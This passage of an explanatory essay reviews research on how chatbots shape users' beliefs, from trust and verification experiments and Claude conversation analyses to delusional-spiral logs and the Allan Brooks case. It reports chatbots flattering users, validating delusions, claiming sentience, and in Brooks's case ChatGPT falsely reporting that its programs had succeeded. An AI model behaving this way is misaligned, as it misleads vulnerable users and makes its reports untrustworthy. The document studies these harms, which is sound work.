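Whether people checked depended mostly on their own habits. Eighty-two people consulted an ordinary website on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. The real share of people who never check is probably higher, because the researchers excluded participants who rushed through the questions agreeing with everything.

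People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check the answers, even though they are also the most likely to accept a wrong one. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

Checking did not reliably help either. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, but clearly so only when the first chatbot had been right. This is partly because search results for these questions are themselves misleading. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

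Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for these participants as for those using the neutral version, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. The study measured reliance on the chatbot and did not measure whether beliefs changed.

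Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot can prompt people to check its answers. Each of the 477 participants chose a question from a prepared list, put it to what was presented as a new health assistant, and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was and whether its interface had a small warning icon, a verification button that participants had to click, an optional one, or none of these.

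People found the more conversational chatbot more credible. Liao and Sundar suggest that this is because it weakened the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that only people who clicked a button to verify trusted the chatbot less, and that nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. People who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims.

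People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the fairest test of verification compares people who had to click with people who had no button. Participants had also picked their question from a list, so they had little reason to hope for a particular answer. If the woman with the headaches had been offered an optional button beside the Danish study, she might well have ignored it, because she got the answer she expected.

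### Who corrects the mistake

A correction can also come from the chatbot itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them it liked Italian food. Drew made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

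| Source of the correction | Fall in belief, in points on a seven-point scale | Trustworthiness of Drew (1 to 7) | Expertise of Drew (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Some took the admission as a sign of honesty. One person whose correction came from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

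With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in belief. Every group received a correction, so some of the fall in belief may have had other causes. There was also no later follow-up. Unless participants already held the false belief before the experiment, it was only minutes old when it was corrected, as in the conspiracy experiments that ended with a corrective conversation. Sen and Lee describe self-correction as preserving Drew's credibility, but they did not measure credibility before the correction, so it may have fallen in all three groups.

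People who said they had confided more in Drew changed their minds more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. This suggests that a chatbot could be more effective at correcting people who feel close to it. However, participants described the relationship after the correction, so those who found the correction convincing may have remembered the whole conversation more warmly.

Several of Drew's users said the chatbot's correction had increased their trust in it, which is not obviously desirable. The chatbot had still made an error, and Jones and colleagues found that people who learned of an adviser's errors sensibly relied on it less. Higher trust could keep users open to the chatbot's future corrections, but also to its future mistakes. An experiment could test this by having the chatbot make another true claim and another false one after correcting itself.

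The researchers had scripted Drew's correction, but an ordinary chatbot has to detect its mistake first, and the tests of language models showed that models tend to be overconfident in their earlier answers. If the error is discovered a week later, the user may have closed the conversation and never see the correction.

### Broader answers

A chatbot can also change what evidence a user sees before she forms a firm belief. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, which found that people tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy is more likely to search for its risks, and the results then mostly describe risks.

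In one set of studies, researchers randomly assigned people to search for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their search term on all six topics. The same happened when people read one-sided answers by ChatGPT, even though the answers ended with a brief mention of the opposing view.

In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had chosen their search term to confirm a belief, and leaving them out did not change the results. This is confirmation bias without an obvious motive. The woman with the headaches asked the chatbot whether the meter could be the cause. If she had asked what commonly causes headaches at home, it might have told her about eye strain and poor sleep.

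Leung and Urminsky also tested a remedy with 793 people who asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of similar length covering several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended with more positive views of ageing, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40. They found it just as useful and relevant, so a company could probably broaden its chatbot's answers without annoying users.

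That result shows that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they make beliefs more accurate, because the researchers compared average views and had no correct answer to score them against. In an earlier study that comes closer to measuring entrenchment, 751 participants rated the health effects of caffeine before and after a Google search. Some used their own search terms, while others had to search for both benefits and risks. Initial beliefs strongly predicted later ones in both groups, but slightly less in the second, where each point of initial difference predicted a difference of 0.55 points afterwards, compared with 0.64 in the first.

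Balance can also mislead when the evidence is lopsided. If nearly all the good studies find that smart meters do not cause headaches, an answer that gives equal space to both sides makes the claim that they do look stronger than it is. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some users to misinformation. They also expect smaller benefits on politically polarised topics and for people who hold strong views. A better instruction might be to include the best evidence against the user's suggestion and state how the evidence as a whole divides.

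### Questions for the user

Asking users to broaden their own searches worked less well in Leung and Urminsky's studies. Asking people to run a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, although with 130 participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

Asking people to imagine the opposite search helped more. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before searching, half considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. Among these people, the gap in belief between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points, and it was 1.67 among those who got the question only after giving their rating. The question cut the gap by about half and took little effort, but people had to imagine the missing evidence instead of reading it.

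A chatbot could adapt this by asking a user, before it answers, what would count against her theory. It could also ask her for a checkable prediction, such as whether her headaches are as common on days she spends away from home. A prediction might help because people tend to remember corrections that surprise them, as in hypercorrection. But having to defend an answer could lead her to come up with an explanation for it, and the firefighter experiment showed how well such explanations persist. Every participant in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave an answer and a confidence rating before talking to the adviser, so the results can't show whether this made them more or less open to correction.

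*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of question, about the user's needs. Its 180 participants used a chatbot for decisions such as choosing an apartment. When the chatbot first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences, they were more satisfied, spent less time examining its answer and accepted more answers that broke one of their stated requirements. The study measured acceptance, not belief. Still, if a chatbot asks the woman where her bed is and how long she has had the headaches, it may seem to have investigated the meter theory when it has only collected details.

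### Beliefs without prompt feedback

People often ask chatbots questions without soon learning whether the answers were right. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on advice about diet, money or careers may arrive late or reflect many other causes, and that feedback on historical, interpersonal and political matters may never arrive. Their experiments with immediate, authoritative feedback are therefore a best case.

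Feedback on long-run health beliefs is often misleading rather than absent. Suppose the woman's headaches vary randomly from month to month, averaging 8 days a month, and she has the meter removed after a month with 14. The next month will probably be closer to 8 whatever she does, so it will look as if removing the meter worked. This would seem like proof from her own life, and she would reasonably trust the chatbot more. To learn whether the meter affects her headaches, she would need to compare many days with and without it, preferably without knowing which were which.

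In politics, the effects of a policy may take years to appear, and nobody can observe how the same country would have fared without it. People also tend to learn about the results from sources they chose for their political leanings. Feedback from a fact-checker works only if the user accepts the fact-checker as an authority. Participants in the experiments had little reason to doubt the answer key. A believer in a conspiracy theory can even treat an official denial as part of the plot.

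A user could instead test a chatbot on questions she can check and infer how far to trust it on the others. This works only if the chatbot is about as accurate on both. A chatbot may be excellent at arithmetic and capital cities, which are easy to check, and still agree too readily with a worried user's theory about her symptoms. Its good record would then make her more likely to believe it about her symptoms, where she most needs to be careful.

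## Conversation logs, case reports and surveys

Many people discuss personal matters with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. The answers depend heavily on the question. In one survey, 13% of American teenagers reported using generative AI for emotional support, while in another, 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship.

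Most factual questions people ask chatbots stay private, but on X users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Anyone can check these public answers for accuracy, but researchers need whole conversations to see whether the person who asked changed their mind, because the public answers seldom show it.

### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded about 93% as irrelevant, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how far the remaining 110,233 could distort the user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a minor error counted as mild, validating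 a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information as severe. The model also described the worrying conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions.

Severe cases made up 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily. But the rate is based on what the chatbot wrote, and a user may read a false statement without believing it.

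Sharma and colleagues therefore used a second set of instructions to look for signs that the user had adopted a false belief. A declaration such as "I'm convinced now" counted, as did an action the user reported taking because of the belief. Remarks such as "that makes sense" or "good point" did not count, because people say such things out of politeness. The belief had to be false, and the model had to choose "unknown" if the evidence was unclear. By this standard, the user adopted or became surer of a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

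The standard misses many cases because the researchers did not link conversations by the same user. If the woman with the headaches asked about the meter in one conversation and accused the power company in another, neither conversation alone would show that the chatbot had changed her mind. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably a lower bound.

Errors by the classifier could also inflate the count. On 50 test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 matched a human's severity ratings 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The researchers checked the instructions for detecting adopted beliefs on only a handful of positive examples. The model also had to judge which beliefs were false, so if Claude tends to make a particular mistake and a user adopts it, another Claude model may not flag it.

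The rate is also per conversation rather than per person, so five such conversations in 10,000 could come from five people or from one person who returned five times. The second pattern would be stronger evidence of entrenchment, but the data cannot distinguish between the two.

### Validation and false precision

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated moderate or severe, Claude most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed. The next most common problem was false precision, meaning specific answers to questions that nobody could answer, such as what an absent person was thinking. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe conversations, about health pseudoscience such as the supposed harm from electromagnetic fields, Claude often dropped its initial caution after the user objected.

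The classifier's instructions listed "definitely" and "absolutely" as warning signs, along with specific figures such as an 80% chance. A percentage is useful for calibration only if the chatbot has some basis for it. If the woman asks how likely it is that the power company is hiding something, "80%" may sound more careful than "definitely" but be just as unfounded.

Users usually sought validation and built on it, and rarely tested the claims against reality. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This fits the feedback loop in the formal models, but the classification method accounts for some of the pattern. The classifying model had instructions to give a lower severity rating if the user pushed back, and to treat a user's gradual acceptance of bolder claims as a sign of distortion. Conversations in which users resisted were therefore less likely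 to enter this part of the analysis.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for a harm the study measured, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. These figures also include cases in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about her symptoms.

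### Ratings and trends

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their view of reality, and to those in which they adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs up less often than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice.

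Part of this difference follows from how the researchers identified the cases. Someone who thanks a chatbot for opening her eyes has declared a belief and is also likely to press thumbs up. The evidence that people had acted against their values often came from expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are likely to press thumbs down. Still, the ratings show why a company can't rely on user complaints to find false beliefs, since a person who has adopted one thinks she has learned something.

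Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that could distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make replies of this kind much more or less common.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model.

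A change in what people rate could produce the same trend. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 rated conversations are harmful and 500 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the harmful share rises from 1% to 1.33%, although the number of harmful conversations stays the same. The share of conversations in which people adopted a false belief or acted against their values rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again towards the end of the period.

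### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues instead started with people who said a chatbot had harmed them. They obtained logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model label each message. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 78% of a test sample.

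About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. It also sometimes dismissed counterevidence for them, as people do for themselves in motivated reasoning.

The paper's headline figure for sycophancy is less informative, because the signs of sycophancy included summarising what the user had said, which a careful adviser would also do. Such summaries occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Averaged across users, more than 70% of messages showed at least one sign, though the paper elsewhere gives a figure above 80%.

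Conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, though people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to send them. The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages. A user who believes the chatbot is sentient has a reason to trust it that is unrelated to its accuracy.

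These logs cannot show how often heavy use leads to delusions, because the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without being harmed. If chatbots also told those people in a third of messages that their ideas were important, that praise alone would not explain the spirals.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, was 47 at the time and had no history of mental illness. His case is unusually well documented. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives many of the messages with their dates, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints a New York Times investigation from August 2025 that drew on the whole transcript. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce, so he had built up his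 trust in it mostly on everyday questions. He told the newspaper that he always felt it was right.

On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT had told him he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what leading thinkers were only beginning to whisper.

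Around midnight Brooks asked ChatGPT, "Do I sound crazy, or like someone who is delusional?" It answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had not finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education. Brooks also got early encouragement from four friends, who were enthusiastic about the screenshots he sent them.

Over the next few days, ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence, suggested applying the theory to cryptography. It wrote real programs to test the idea, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks could not read the code. On May 13 he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop and whether the discovery existed only within their conversation. It answered that it was not playing a role and that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

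ChatGPT then claimed that it and Brooks had broken modern encryption, and urged him to warn the authorities. On May 15, he wrote to the American National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. Almost nobody replied. This would normally count against a world-changing discovery, but ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious. On May 17, it added that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street for a black van.

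Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT about this, it listed reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur and offered to write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

Brooks also asked Gemini, which he used at work. It replied that if the theory were viable, he would have a mind almost unprecedented in human history. Brooks was reassured by the praise and overlooked the condition, and ChatGPT enthusiastically agreed with Gemini's answer.

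By about the eighteenth day, he was using the theory to decode supposed messages from aliens. He wrote to dozens of astronomers, including junior ones, and again heard nothing. This silence was harder to explain away, because he could understand why a famous scientist would ignore him, but not why everyone would. Michigan Public (2026) likewise reports that his certainty began to weaken when nobody responded.

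On May 24 he opened a new conversation with Gemini. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that a chatbot could have played along with his excitement and produced a convincing but false story. For about half an hour, he copied replies between Gemini and ChatGPT. ChatGPT defended the theory at first and then admitted that it was false.

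### What did and did not break the belief

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. If ChatGPT would have said yes whether or not his theory was true, its answers gave him no evidence. But if he treated each reassurance as independent evidence, just 1.1 times as likely if the theory was true as if it was false, 50 of them would multiply his odds by about 117, enough to raise someone's confidence from 1% to 54%. Checking repeatedly with the same source can therefore make a careful person more confident without giving them any new information.

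According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but went on spiralling. At one point Brooks told ChatGPT that it had become his hype man. It agreed, and this comforted him for a while.

ChatGPT cheerfully admitted fault, in a way, but did not withdraw any of the claims. The scripted correction in Sen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, identified a false statement and retracted it. The interface also displayed a warning at the bottom of every conversation that ChatGPT can make mistakes. This was true but gave Brooks no reason to doubt one claim more than another. In its second answer, Gemini gave him a very low probability that the particular claim was true and another explanation for everything he had seen.

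Several things had changed at once, so it is unclear how much the number mattered. Brooks had framed the question neutrally and started a new conversation, and weeks of silence had already weakened his confidence. The New York Times attributes Gemini's success to receiving the whole story in a single message instead of building it up gradually. That can't be the full explanation, because Gemini had encouraged him the first time he asked it, which was also outside the conversation with ChatGPT. The neutral wording probably mattered too.

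The newspaper also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked them to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. So the same family of models that rescued Brooks could also have misled him. Someone who wants a second opinion should probably ask in a new conversation, with chat memory turned off, and leave out the first chatbot's conclusions and their own hopes.

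Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, applied automated classifiers to a part of the transcript with more than 200 messages. In Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. OpenAI had developed these classifiers with MIT and published them, Futurism reports, so a company could have detected this pattern automatically. But the figures come from one conversation that Adler already knew had gone wrong, and do not show how many false alarms the classifiers would raise in ordinary use.

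Brooks's belief fits only part of the definition of entrenchment. He held it with high certainty and kept it despite his brother's objections. But he abandoned it within an hour of receiving a clear rebuttal, and he hasn't returned to it and now campaigns against such chatbots. His certainty seems to have depended on daily validation. Two other members of the Human Line group, whom Milton interviewed, also stopped believing after outside events. One had hired programmers, who found that the software he thought was revolutionary was meaningless, and the other realised that his theory was nonsense after his wife left him. People who never stop believing are unlikely to join a support group for those who have recovered, so we can't tell from the group how many spirals end this way.

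### Newer models in old conversations

Most of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests later chatbots on real conversations from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. In each of its 677 test cases, a model receives part of a user's history and writes the next reply, which the researchers check for 16 behaviours associated with spirals. They also compare the results with the original chatbot's replies. As of August 2026, current chatbots still showed these behaviours.

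This test is harder than an exam question with a false suggestion attached, because the model sees a long conversation in which a chatbot has already endorsed the delusion. It is also slightly unfair to new models, because one that would have corrected Brooks on the first evening still has to start from the point where GPT-4o left him. The test measures whether a model can pull someone out of a spiral, so a model that does badly would not necessarily have started one.

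### Counting cases

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the illness, and leaves out people who hold a false belief but are not ill. A Santa Clara University account of chatbot psychosis quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

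The Human Line Project counts people who come forward. Brooks helps to run its support group, which had more than 200 members by January 2026. Chandra and colleagues report that the project had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. The count depends on how many people have heard of the organisation and are willing to describe what happened to them, so it can rise without spirals becoming more common.

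Lawsuits have also multiplied. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including one on behalf of Brooks. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The complaints present only one side's allegations, but a trial could reveal complete chat logs and internal company tests, which researchers rarely see.

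### Cause or coincidence

The usual clinical hypothesis is that a chatbot's agreement and a user's unusual idea strengthen each other. Chandra and colleagues trace this hypothesis partly to a 2025 paper by Dohnány and colleagues. Some researchers call the process a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. Moore and colleagues write that in cognitive models of psychosis, an overvalued idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. When a person withdraws from friends to talk to a chatbot, the chatbot's validation replaces that testing.

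The main alternative explanation is that people who are already becoming unwell turn to chatbots. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little, have grand ideas and want to discuss them at three in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. Delusions have also long incorporated new technology, so the presence of a chatbot in a delusion doesn't show that it caused the illness. A 1919 paper, for example, described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

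Some of the people in these cases were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into existing delusions. The term "AI psychosis" covers both new delusions and existing ones that deepen, though the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that it is not a clinical diagnosis.

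Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 800 million users, that is 24 million people. If their first episodes were spread evenly over 60 years, 400,000 users would have one each year. A few hundred documented cases, or 38 patients in a review of psychiatric notes that Moore and colleagues cite, therefore cannot show that chatbots have made psychosis more common.

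The content of the conversations is better evidence that chatbots contribute. Brooks asked about pi, and ChatGPT introduced the claims about broken encryption and surveillance and the idea of writing to security agencies. Illness might explain why he was receptive, but not where these ideas came from. Experts disagreed about whether he had been ill. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

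Psychiatrists define delusions by their resistance to evidence. The American diagnostic manual, which Moore and colleagues quote, calls them "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". So someone who hears only confirmation may seem unable to change his mind when he has had little chance to. Brooks, for example, changed his mind when Gemini contradicted him in detail.

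Both explanations can be true of the same person, since a chatbot could prolong a brief episode that it did not start. To estimate how often this happens, comparing the periods before and after a chatbot changes is better than comparing users with non-users, who differ in loneliness, age and much else. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the same time. But OpenAI also changed the model in other ways that spring, and newspapers began to cover the subject, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the memory feature caused the increase.

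A company could get a much clearer answer by introducing such a feature to a random half of its users first and comparing signs of delusion in the two halves. If 0.07% of users normally show such signs, detecting a rise of one-tenth would take about 2.4 million people in each group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company could use the same method to test whether more cautious replies reduce everyday false beliefs, such as the one about the smart meter. It would then also have to ask people some weeks later what they believed, because most would never mention the subject to the chatbot again.
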